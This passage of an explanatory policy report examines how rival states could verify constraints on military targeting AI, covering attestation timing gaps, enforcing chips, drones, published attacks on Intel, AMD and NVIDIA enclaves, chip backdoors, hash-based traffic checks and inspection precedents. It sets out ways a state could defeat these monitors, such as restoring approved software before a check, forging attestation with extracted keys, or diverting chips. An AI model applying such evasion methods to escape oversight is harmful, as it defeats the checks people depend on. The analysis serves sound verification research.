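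A could avoid even the wrong report by restoring the approved software in time. If that also takes two hours, A still has 20 hours of unconstrained use, and both reports are valid. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) analyses the same gap, from "time of check to time of use", for malware that enters a device and leaves before the next check. Separate measurements always leave gaps, even when they are taken at random times. The paper considers it impractical for a device to measure itself often enough to catch even the fastest malware.

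It proposes attestation that covers the whole period since the last report instead of a single instant. For example, a chip could record when its program memory last changed and store that record where the software cannot alter it. Tuesday's report would then show Monday's change even if A had reversed it.

Hourly reports are the more obvious remedy. In the example, B would receive a wrong report, or none, at 13:00 on Monday, an hour before the technicians had finished. This assumes that the conversion takes two hours. If the technicians had prepared everything and needed only ten minutes at the server, A would still have up to 50 minutes before the next report.

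More frequent reports also mean more false alarms. *PADS* (2018), an attestation scheme for groups of moving devices, notes that an uncompromised device may not answer because it is busy, saving its battery or out of range. A compromised device may also stay silent to avoid detection, and the verifier can't tell the difference. In war, devices may also be silent because the enemy is jamming them or because their unit is keeping radio silence, since a transmission can give away its position.

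The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical force of 200 servers, assuming that conversion takes two hours and that 1 percent of reports fail to arrive for innocent reasons.

| What triggers an alarm | Longest unconstrained use before the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One missing daily report | 22 hours | 2 a day |
| One missing six-hourly report | 4 hours | 8 a day |
| One missing hourly report | None | 48 a day |
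| Three missing hourly reports in a row | 1 hour | 1 in about 200 days |

The last rule looks like the best compromise, but its low rate of false alarms assumes that reports fail independently. A jammer silences every unit in the area for as long as it runs. If 50 servers missed three reports in a row, the cause could be jamming, possibly by B's own forces, or the start of a breakout.

Units that cannot transmit could store their reports. In *ERASMUS* (2017), a scheme for unattended devices, each device measures its own software on a fixed schedule and keeps the results until a verifier collects them. One of A's units under radio silence could measure itself every hour and hand over all the results on its return. B would learn of any change that had lasted from one measurement to the next, but perhaps days later, which would be too late by Nitze's standard.

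Engineers designed most of these schemes for owners who want to find intruders on their own devices. Here, A is both the owner and the suspect, and it can take the hardware apart at leisure. *PADS* does not cover physical attacks. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a review of schemes for large groups of devices, describes several that try to detect tampering. These rely on devices frequently signalling each other, changing secrets or attesting, and they all assume that opening a device takes it offline for a noticeable time.

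*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes a strict version of such a scheme, in which devices pass a new secret, called a heartbeat, from one to the next in each period. A device needs the current heartbeat to obtain the following one, so a device that misses a period can't rejoin the network. This would shut out a chip that A had taken to a workshop, but also a drone that had spent the period out of contact behind a hill. The paper offers an extension that copes better with outages and deliberate disruption, but allowing more time for innocent absences also gives A more time to tamper.

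### Chips that refuse to run altered software

Hardware that enforces the constraints would close two of the routes even before B noticed anything, because the chips would not run new software or retrained weights. Aarne and Petrie think that enforcement would give much more meaningful guarantees in weapons than verification alone, because it also covers what a weapon will do in future. Even if A needed other states' consent to change the rules, it could leave gradually by making its own chips without the device, but the others would have time to react.

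Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can block a remote order to stop, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. They conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires unless someone renews it. Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most and that are still at the research stage.

A could also remove the locked chip from the weapon without tampering with the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie have no solution to this. They list as an open question how to build the chip into a weapon so that nobody could easily swap it for an unrestricted one during a war. A second open question is how other states could confirm that A had built it in correctly without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

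The sealed enclosure doesn't help much here, because it protects only what is inside it. Erasing the secret keys penalises A only if A wants to keep using the chip. If A is willing to discard the chip, A needs only another computer that can operate the weapon.

A launcher that accepts only the sealed chip's signed commands would slow the swap, because A would have to replace the launcher's electronics too. Encrypting the model for approved devices would also help, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a state may need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

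Even a delay would be useful to B. Suppose A has 1,000 launchers, each conversion takes three hours and 50 teams do the work. Converting all of them would take 60 hours, during which B might notice the activity by other means. But A could make the replacement parts in peacetime and store them, and it might need only a few dozen launchers for a first strike.

### Systems that nobody has inspected

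These safeguards apply only to equipment that A has declared. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government diverts some of its chips to a secret facility and says it has lost them. The excuse is plausible only if chips sometimes go missing. With enforcing hardware, the participating states could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips.

A might not need many chips. Baker and colleagues, whose verification methods are meant for large-scale AI, note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Aarne and Petrie think it would be quite difficult to make ordinary civilian chips detect that they were operating a military drone and shut down, since a chip can hardly detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

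B would therefore have to rely largely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be a key part of verifying AI treaties, and suggest that an international authority could interview the people who work on each state's projects. Aarne and Petrie think states may often trust their own intelligence services to find the relevant military facilities, but add that some dangerous military uses of AI may have no facility that is easy to detect.

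### Locks that A can or cannot remove

Enforcement also raises a dilemma for the owner. If A's officers can switch the constraint off in an emergency, B has to expect them to do so in a war, the case B worries about most. If they can't, A's defence depends on a lock that might fail or that an enemy might learn to trigger. Aarne and Petrie remark that if a country's military relies largely on AI, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. Their subject is civilian control of the armed forces, but a general would object even more strongly to a lock if a rival state held one of the keys.

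The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a military might react to constraints on its AI. According to Küsters and Conradie, officials called Claude's guardrails "woke AI", although no foreign government had any say in them. Küsters and Conradie reply that guardrails make a model's behaviour predictable for its supervisors, so removing them does not make the system more capable. A commander could accept that argument and still refuse constraints that only foreigners could lift.

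Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise they call a *binding commitment*. The chip's owner locks it into a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot undo this before the period ends, and can prove to others that the lock is in place. The owner would renew the commitment well before it expired, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

For example, A could lock its servers for 90 days at a time and promise to renew on day 60. If it did not renew, B would have 30 days to prepare. A would need no foreign permission to regain control, but if a war began on day 10, its servers would stay locked for another 80 days. A shorter period would reduce this risk but give B less warning.

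Petrie and colleagues lean towards using, at least at first, devices that only verify, perhaps with binding commitments, and that no outside party can force to accept new rules. States might see an internationally imposed ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and it could also be less stable than verification.

The agreement could also allow an override that lets A's officers release the constraint at any time, with the chip immediately signing a notice and sending it to B. A could block the notice by cutting the connection, and B would again have to interpret the silence. The override would still let an honest A deal with an emergency without secretly breaking the agreement.

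### When a state openly stops verifying

Verification-only devices cannot prevent A from announcing that it will send no more reports. Aarne and Petrie accept this but argue that verification can still hold if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. A would have to expect B to drop its own constraints too, so A would gain only a temporary advantage before facing an unconstrained opponent.

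They even argue that removable constraints can make an agreement more stable. If locks on the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could act freely while its rivals were still working out how to unlock their own chips. With verification alone, the rivals can remove their own constraints as soon as they detect the violation.

How long A's advantage lasts depends on how quickly B responds as well as how often reports arrive. Suppose B's government takes six hours to decide on a response, and its technicians need two hours to carry it out. With daily reports, A is ready at 14:00 on Monday, B receives the bad report at noon on Tuesday and B's forces are ready at 20:00, so A has a lead of 30 hours. With hourly reports, B receives the bad report at 13:00 on Monday and is ready at 21:00, which cuts the lead to seven hours. Even more frequent reports would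 shorten it by less than an hour, because B would still need eight hours to decide on its response and carry it out.

Aarne and Petrie think a state could not currently plausibly gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours. But they are discussing broad agreements on the development and use of AI, in which they expect rivals to compete over a longer period. A surprise attack on airfields could do a great deal of damage in seven hours, let alone 30. Removing the approval step would help A choose targets faster but would not give it more missiles, so the lead would matter most if the speed of choosing targets had been limiting the attack.

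A must also fear B's threat to respond in kind. Küsters and Conradie name three conditions under which reputation and reciprocity can restrain a state: the two sides must deal with each other repeatedly, be able to observe each other's behaviour, and care enough about their future dealings. A government fighting for its survival may not expect any future dealings. If B does respond in kind, civilians face a second army without an approval step.

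False alarms are more dangerous under this arrangement. If B mistook a jammed connection for a breakout and removed its own constraints, A would detect a real violation and might remove its constraints too. The agreement could collapse even though neither side wanted to leave it. A and B would need a quick way to explain missing reports, such as a direct line between their commands or an inspector who could reach the unit that had stopped reporting within hours.

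### Data centres and drones

These safeguards work much better in a data centre, or in a fixed command post like A's, than on a drone.

| | Data centre | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the verifier | Usually continuous | Often jammed or deliberately silent |
| Physical inspection | Repeated visits to a known building | Many small machines that keep moving |
| Capture by an enemy | Rare | Common |
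| Loss | Uncommon and fairly easy to investigate | Frequent and hard to investigate |

A missing report from a data centre is unusual, and an inspector can go and investigate. Many drones, however, are out of contact for part of each mission. A jammer that stops a drone from sending its report can also stop it from receiving an officer's approval, and A's rule forbids the drone to attack without that approval. A therefore has the strongest reason to remove the rule from the drones B knows least about.

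Capture is a risk for A because a drone that comes down behind B's lines gives B's engineers a sealed chip and plenty of time to study it. If they extracted its signing key, they could forge reports in that drone's name, and if they learned how the lock worked, they might be able to trigger it in other drones. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* describes the minimum defence as ensuring that compromising one device does not endanger the rest, which requires each device to have its own key. Even with separate keys, a design flaw in an enforcing lock would endanger the whole fleet.

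Heavy losses also make it easier to hide a diversion. According to Kallenborn, both Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones because they lose so many. If A lost 10,000 drones a month and secretly converted 200 more while reporting them as lost, the converted drones would be about 2 percent of the reported losses. Inspectors could not find and examine every wreck to check, whereas 200 chips missing from a data centre would need an explanation.

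A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would avoid much of this difficulty. Altmann considers it the best option for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings, and no software update can add those. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give up these weapons soon.

A and B could instead keep the targeting model in a data centre and build drones that cannot select targets themselves. Each drone would have a checkpoint that accepts only signed commands, and inspectors could examine a random sample of drones at their bases between flights. Most of the verification would then happen where connections are reliable and inspectors can return. But the drones would be of little use whenever the enemy jammed their connection, so armed forces that expect jamming have a strong reason to put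 the model on board.

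## Could rival states trust the chips?

Every hardware check described so far depends on a sound chip. But A keeps the server in its own building, where its engineers can open it at any time without B watching. And if B or one of B's allies made the chip, A has to worry that it might contain a *backdoor*, a hidden function that leaks data or lets an outsider switch the server off.

The choice of maker determines which worry is greater, but no choice removes both.

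| Who made the chip | What A fears | What B fears |
|---|---|---|
| A's own industry | Little | The maker has kept copies of the signing keys and will help A forge reports |
| B's industry, or an ally's | A backdoor that leaks data or disables the server | A's laboratories will extract the keys |
| A neutral country's industry | B's spies have infiltrated the factory | A's spies have infiltrated the factory, or A's laboratories will extract the keys |

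### Attacks on commercial enclaves

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least five attacks that broke the enclaves Intel and AMD sell. The table covers four of them.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Limited physical access to the server | Under €50 | Protection of memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
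| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of keys on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and attestation of NVIDIA GPUs |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the server's software | None | Protection of memory on AMD SEV-SNP, and its attestation reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Protection of virtual machines on Intel TDX, and its attestation reports |

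The fifth attack, WireTap, also requires physical access. According to Intel, WireTap and Battering RAM can both reach the keys that sign SGX's attestation reports. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. The university warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace and has no easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware.

TEE.fail affects AI systems most directly. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, so an attacker could run AI workloads without enclave protection. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

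The DDRop attack gave its discoverers full control of protected virtual machines on Intel's TDX, but its effect on AMD's chips was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can fix it. The Fabricked attack needs no physical access, so physically guarding the chips would not prevent it. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked worked every time.

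If A extracted its own server's signing key, B could no longer rely on that server's attestation reports. A could load the rule file with the 600-second limit and still sign a report containing 6af1, the value B expects. It might also extract the key that the launcher recognises and sign release commands without the rule-checker. If B captured one of A's servers, it might be able to use the same weaknesses to read the secret model inside.

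SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a user check a genuine server and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects WhatsApp's private AI service, one of the commercial systems whose checks Gloria Z suggests treaty inspectors could adapt.

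State A could use a compliant server to answer State B's attestation requests while a different server controlled the missiles. This would be harder if the launcher accepted only commands signed with the attested server's key, as long as that key stayed secret.

### What the vendors promise and what a treaty needs

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. It took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* on an attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Both companies acknowledged DDRop but called it out of scope too. Schneier, a security expert, rejects this defence and calls physical access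 "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The vendors' position makes some sense for a cloud customer. Gloria Z explains that the original designs were mainly meant to stop software attacks, such as those by an administrator with full control of the operating system. Locked cages and security cameras deter the occasional dishonest employee from tampering with the hardware. Under a treaty, however, the party that might tamper is the company or army that owns the cages and employs the guards.

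A state also has advantages that a dishonest cloud operator usually lacks. It can buy hundreds of the same chip, practise on them in its own laboratories and attack the real server only once the method is reliable. It can pressure chip companies within its borders, and its intelligence services can recruit people inside foreign ones. University teams broke these products with equipment that cost less than a laptop, so B should assume that A's laboratories could break them too.

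Gloria Z thinks enclaves could still be useful despite these problems. Complex systems always have bugs, and years of testing by friendly attackers could remove many of them. But a company gains little from making its product withstand a foreign intelligence service. Some defences would also slow the chip down, because the features that leak information are often the ones that make it fast. The chip's performance counters, which inspectors might want to read to see how heavily it has been used, can also reveal secrets about what it was computing.

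Commercial products also change faster than weapons do. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced the end of SGX five years after adding it to mainstream servers. Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will support existing systems into the early 2030s. Intel gave no security reason and now favours TDX. A missile system can stay in service for decades, so A and B might have to replace the enclave and repeat their examination several times over that time.

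### Keys, backdoors and the dispute over NVIDIA

Even if nobody can open the chip, B still depends on the maker that supplied the chip's secret key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. For current products, a few companies hold this power, chiefly AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Requiring signatures from several parties would spread the trust, and a chip could derive its key from tiny physical irregularities in its silicon instead of receiving it from the factory. Gloria Z still considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept.

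On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors. It cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, and statements by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already mature technologies. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

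NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, and argued that such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed software for checking a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which would use the chips' confidential computing features.

NVIDIA's denial doesn't show that its chips lack a kill switch, since a company that had hidden one would also deny it. The dispute also affects the design of treaty hardware, because verification might need the same functions that alarmed the Chinese regulator. A guarantee processor that reports its location and stops the chip when a licence expires is a disclosed off-switch. A state that already suspects chips of containing hidden off-switches will want to know exactly who can operate this one.

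### Building a chip together

Commercial security chips would be the quickest starting point for Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt these chips would be secure enough, because chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors and buyers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. Open designs are more promising. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish security chip designs that anyone can examine, though the projects have limited resources.

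Publishing a design doesn't remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that engineers from rival states could design a new chip together and justify every choice to each other. A choice that served no stated purpose would then stand out. Joint design matters most for the sealed enclosure, because engineers can apply mathematical proofs to software and chip logic but have nothing equivalent for the enclosure.

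If the two blocs can't agree on one processor, each could make its own to the same specification. Everything passing in or out of the AI chip would go through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be hard to use, since the other would not produce the same result. The blocs could also place one enclosure inside another. A country outside both blocs could trust the device if it believed they were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative cost increase from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price.

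But either bloc could lock the device by making the processor it supplied return a wrong answer. In a data centre, this would cost money and start an argument, but in A's missile battery it would let B disarm A at the moment of an attack. A could avoid this by using a device that only recorded the mismatch, but that device would no longer enforce the constraint. A would also still have to accept B's processor inside its weapon and make sure that the processor had no hidden radio.

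Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each has a strong interest in building enclosures the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the guarantee processor, because its maker could deliberately put a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

A good design helps only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose controls at each stage of production:

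- The factory's machines would make only the approved design, and any change would need authorisation from a representative of an international body.
- Cameras and resident staff, for example one person from each major bloc, would watch the work. Employees would undergo checks for links to intelligence agencies.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and chance would decide which testing site received which chips.
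- Chips would travel between sites in packaging that reveals any attempt to open it.
- Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so A could not arrange to buy a batch that its own agents had sabotaged.

They would also subject about one finished device in 1,000 to much harder tests. Examiners would feed it unexpected inputs, try to open it to see whether it disabled itself, and compare detailed images of some chips with the design. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. A footnote in the proposal wrongly describes this as the chance that the sample contains none.

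The chance of finding a compromised device depends heavily on how many there are. With 3,000, it rises to 95 percent. With 50, which might be enough for a first strike by a few dozen launchers, it falls to about 5 percent. To have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of those 50, examiners would need to test about one device in 50. That may be affordable for weapons, because armies buy far fewer chips for them than data centres buy.

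The calculation also assumes that examiners will recognise a compromised chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, cites researchers who hid a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon during production. The change added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Behavioural tests might expose the backdoor, but only if the examiners happened to trigger it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its intended design as an open research problem. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful and think states could reach a very high degree of assurance, given enough time.

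### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two-sided problem with much simpler machines. The neutron count of 1989 could show whether a canister held one warhead or three. Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead takes more detailed radiation measurements, which would reveal secrets of its design. Researchers therefore proposed an *information barrier*, an instrument that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Each side has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other, because the state that owns the warhead must be sure that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must be sure that the green light comes from the measurement and not from a hidden switch.

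According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review of the field that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

To reduce the risk of sabotaged chips, researchers at Princeton University built a prototype device for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. The chip was designed before anyone was planning such inspections, so its designers had no reason to sabotage them. An expert can also examine a chip this simple in full, which would be much harder with NVIDIA's H100 and its 80 billion transistors.

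Unlike its language model, A's rule-checker does not need modern chips. It has to check a signature and make a few comparisons, which a very simple processor might be able to do, though an old one would be slow at checking signatures. A and B are therefore more likely to agree on hardware for checking the approval rule than for running the model that proposes the targets.

### Checking without a trusted chip

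Cankaya concludes that researchers should put much less effort into AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. Each side would instead trust only its own equipment, and the two would check each other. The design builds on the device of Cankaya and colleagues that hashes a data centre's traffic. Applied to A, it would work as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Only the hashes leave the building. A keeps the traffic itself and a list of what it was for.
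2. A glass splitter gives A a copy of everything that B's tap transmits. A calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
3. B later selects hashes at random. A brings the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own facility, where a computer that A trusts and one that B trusts both receive it.
4. Each computer compares the traffic with the hashes and runs the declared work again. It checks that the output is the same and that the agreed rules allow it.
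5. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

B's equipment might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, A would convert each signal to electricity and back to light before it left the building, which erases such differences. B would receive a copy of the new signal to confirm that A had not changed its content. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts that do no computing. The most important are the splitters, which are made of fused glass fibres that an expert can examine under a microscope.

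B could still extract a little information by rigging its computer to fail to agree, since each failure could pass one bit to B. Ten failures would reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, but a single bit can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about a military operation. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on these failures, with an investigation if B exceeds it.

A hash check can also fail because of an accidental fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, so the two sides would need a procedure for distinguishing errors from cheating. Differences in rounding between chips can cause mismatches too. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that obtained identical results from language models on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU by controlling the order of the calculations.

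The design can deter A from cheating without making it impossible, as long as the chance of detection, multiplied by the losses A would suffer if caught, is greater than what A expects to gain. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to hide every attempt. This reasoning works in peacetime but fails in a breakout, when A may no longer care what B finds out.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should use parts that manufacturers already sell, so that states could install it within weeks or months. These are requirements rather than test results, and Cankaya presents the design as a draft for other experts to criticise.

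Cankaya doubts that seals alone will protect hardware against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, so the scheme relies on physically guarding the building instead of trusting the chips. Someone has to record who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors have to detect radio or sound signals that bypass the taps.

### Outside the data centre

A fixed command post could use parts of this scheme. A's targeting server handles far less traffic than a data centre, so storing the records would be easier. B could rerun the agreed rule-checker on old inputs and discover that A's server had accepted an approval after 75 seconds. But all traffic between the server and its radios and launchers would have to pass through the taps. B's guards and sensors would also have to stay at one of A's most sensitive sites during a war, when B might be trying to bomb it.

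A drone is a much worse fit. It can't carry guards, and its main input is video from its own camera, which A would have to store in full before anyone could repeat the model's computation. If the drone crashed, the video might be lost.

Baker and colleagues combine chip-based methods with others that rely on people. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent layers of verification, each able in principle to detect violations by itself. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, but the last column of the table extends their list to a drone.

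| Layer | Main weakness in a data centre | Use on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Possible, but A can open the drone unobserved |
| Taps on the links between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Little, because there may be only one chip |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems and a need for separate trusted computers | Little, because flight conditions disturb the signals |
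| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Much the same as in a data centre |
| Interviews with staff | Accomplices may lie successfully | Much the same as in a data centre |
| National intelligence | Hard for other states to check | Much the same, with wreckage as an extra source |

Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology and could provide some assurance sooner.

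If each of the six layers independently had a 50 percent chance of detecting a particular violation, losing all but the last three would raise A's chance of escaping detection from 1.6 percent to 12.5 percent. The real chance could be higher, because those three are not fully independent. They all work better when more people know about the violation. Replacing the chips in 1,000 launchers would involve hundreds of technicians, any of whom might talk, but a software update that lengthened the 60-second limit across the whole fleet might need only a handful of people.

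## Who would carry out the audits?

Whistleblowers can tell B what they have seen, but B also needs people who can examine A's targeting server. Küsters and Conradie write that the expertise for a meaningful audit is "not yet institutionalized internationally", but they cite no evidence for this. The phrase could mean that nobody knows how to do the work, which would call for research, or that the people who know how have no international body to work for, which would call for a treaty and a budget.

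### Five jobs

An audit of A's 60-second rule would involve at least five jobs, all of them under military secrecy.

| Job | Question for the auditors | Who does similar work today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine chips and firmware | Is the signing key safe, and does the chip have hidden functions? | Chip-security laboratories | No accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no backdoor |
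| Review the rule code | Does the rule-checker block every release it should? | Software security companies | A has to show its source code to foreigners |
| Test the model | How often does it propose forbidden targets, including under pressure? | AI evaluators | No agreed tests, and unstable results |
| Trace the link to the weapon | Can a command reach the launcher without passing the rule-checker? | Weapons engineers | Most work for armed forces or arms makers |
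| Read the logs | Did a person approve each sampled attack? | Digital forensic investigators | Secrecy, and no agreed standard for a genuine decision |

No single profession covers all five, and testing the model is itself several jobs. *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on its March 2025 conference, distinguishes three kinds of test that need different expertise. Reliability tests would check whether A's model recognises missile launchers as often as A claims. Robustness tests would show it launchers in conditions unlike its training data, such as heavy smoke. In security tests, specialists would try to fool it, perhaps by painting a pattern on a truck. A system that passes in one setting needs to be assessed again before A uses it in another.

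The auditors also have to check enough copies of a system to find one that differs from the rest. Afina and Mannsperger recount the case of a financial trading system whose operators installed an update on seven of eight servers and had no automatic check to detect that the eighth lacked it. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes. An auditor who had examined only one of the seven updated servers would have found nothing wrong.

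Secrecy affects every job in the table. To reconstruct an incident, a forensic investigator would want the purchase documents, test results, training data and source code, but Afina and Mannsperger report that military classification often makes these unavailable. Large models also produce more logs than people can read without another AI system's help. The volume of logs is less of a problem for A's approval rule, because a record of 2,000 attacks a year, with a signature and a time for each, is short enough for a few people to check. It becomes unmanageable only if the auditors want to know why the model proposed each target.

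Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits. Its top level resembles what B would want: visits at short notice, hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips, and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. The researchers who devised the scale consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but Ansari judges that states could deploy physical inspection now. B could send inspectors to A's command post tomorrow if A agreed, though they could establish only part of what B wants to know.

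### Resident inspectors, the OPCW and the IAEA

Under the INF Treaty, each superpower could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the exits around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and have a canister opened eight times a year. Among other things, they had to distinguish a second stage 2.87 metres long from one of 3.07 metres. The arrangement continued under START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the American side,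 deployed no more than 30 monitors at Votkinsk, some of them contractors.

B's inspectors could live beside A's command post in the same way. They could stop a truck carrying a second server, but A could load a new rule file without anything passing through the gate.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections with its own staff instead of inspectors from rival states. It enforces a convention in force since 1997 and now has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its inspectors make routine visits and investigate allegations. A member can also request a *challenge inspection* of another member, which cannot refuse it. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification. That gives a chemical plant little time to hide a violation, but A's technicians needed only two hours to put the approved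 software back.

About 100 international civil servants enforce the convention, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The IAEA, which is Küsters and Conradie's model, works on a larger scale. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports, or about 38 inspectors on an average day.

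The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. It can also miss secret programmes. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that IAEA inspections there followed.

The comparison with A's server has another weakness. IAEA, OPCW and START inspectors never had to find out how a working weapon decides what to attack. The IAEA mainly checks that civilian material stays civilian, and the OPCW deals with weapons its members have promised to destroy. START inspectors did visit missiles that both sides kept in service, but they went to count them.

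### What the treaty data suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote one of two analyses from an April 2026 research workshop at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. About 60 arms-control professionals, young researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the centre's treaty database. The analyses are short and exploratory, but they draw on a longer record than any single precedent provides.

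The first analysis covers who carries out inspections under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, an institution provides the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the 4.9 percent rate for two-party treaties. A few cases could change that ratio substantially, because the 4.9 percent represents at most four mechanisms, but the contrast is large enough to remain despite some error.

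Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a practical explanation. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but 20 states would need 380 arrangements for each to inspect all the others. A neutral body avoids this, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If the agreement involves only A and B, mutual inspection therefore fits the record better than the IAEA-like auditor that Küsters and Conradie propose. Their auditor makes more sense once a dozen armed forces have adopted the same constraint layer.

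For a treaty among many states, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger a visit automatically, since states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a country that a great power protects. This monitoring might reveal a secret data centre but not an edited rule file. A and B could still use the automatic trigger. For example, three missing attestation reports in a row could give inspectors the right to visit without either government having to accuse the other.

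The second analysis, in *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic triggers and the number of phases of a weapon's life that are inspected each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for satellites and other national monitoring have lower weights. Readers can change the weights in an interactive tool.

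| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Two | 58.7 |
| New START | Two | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Two | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran and six powers | 48.8 |
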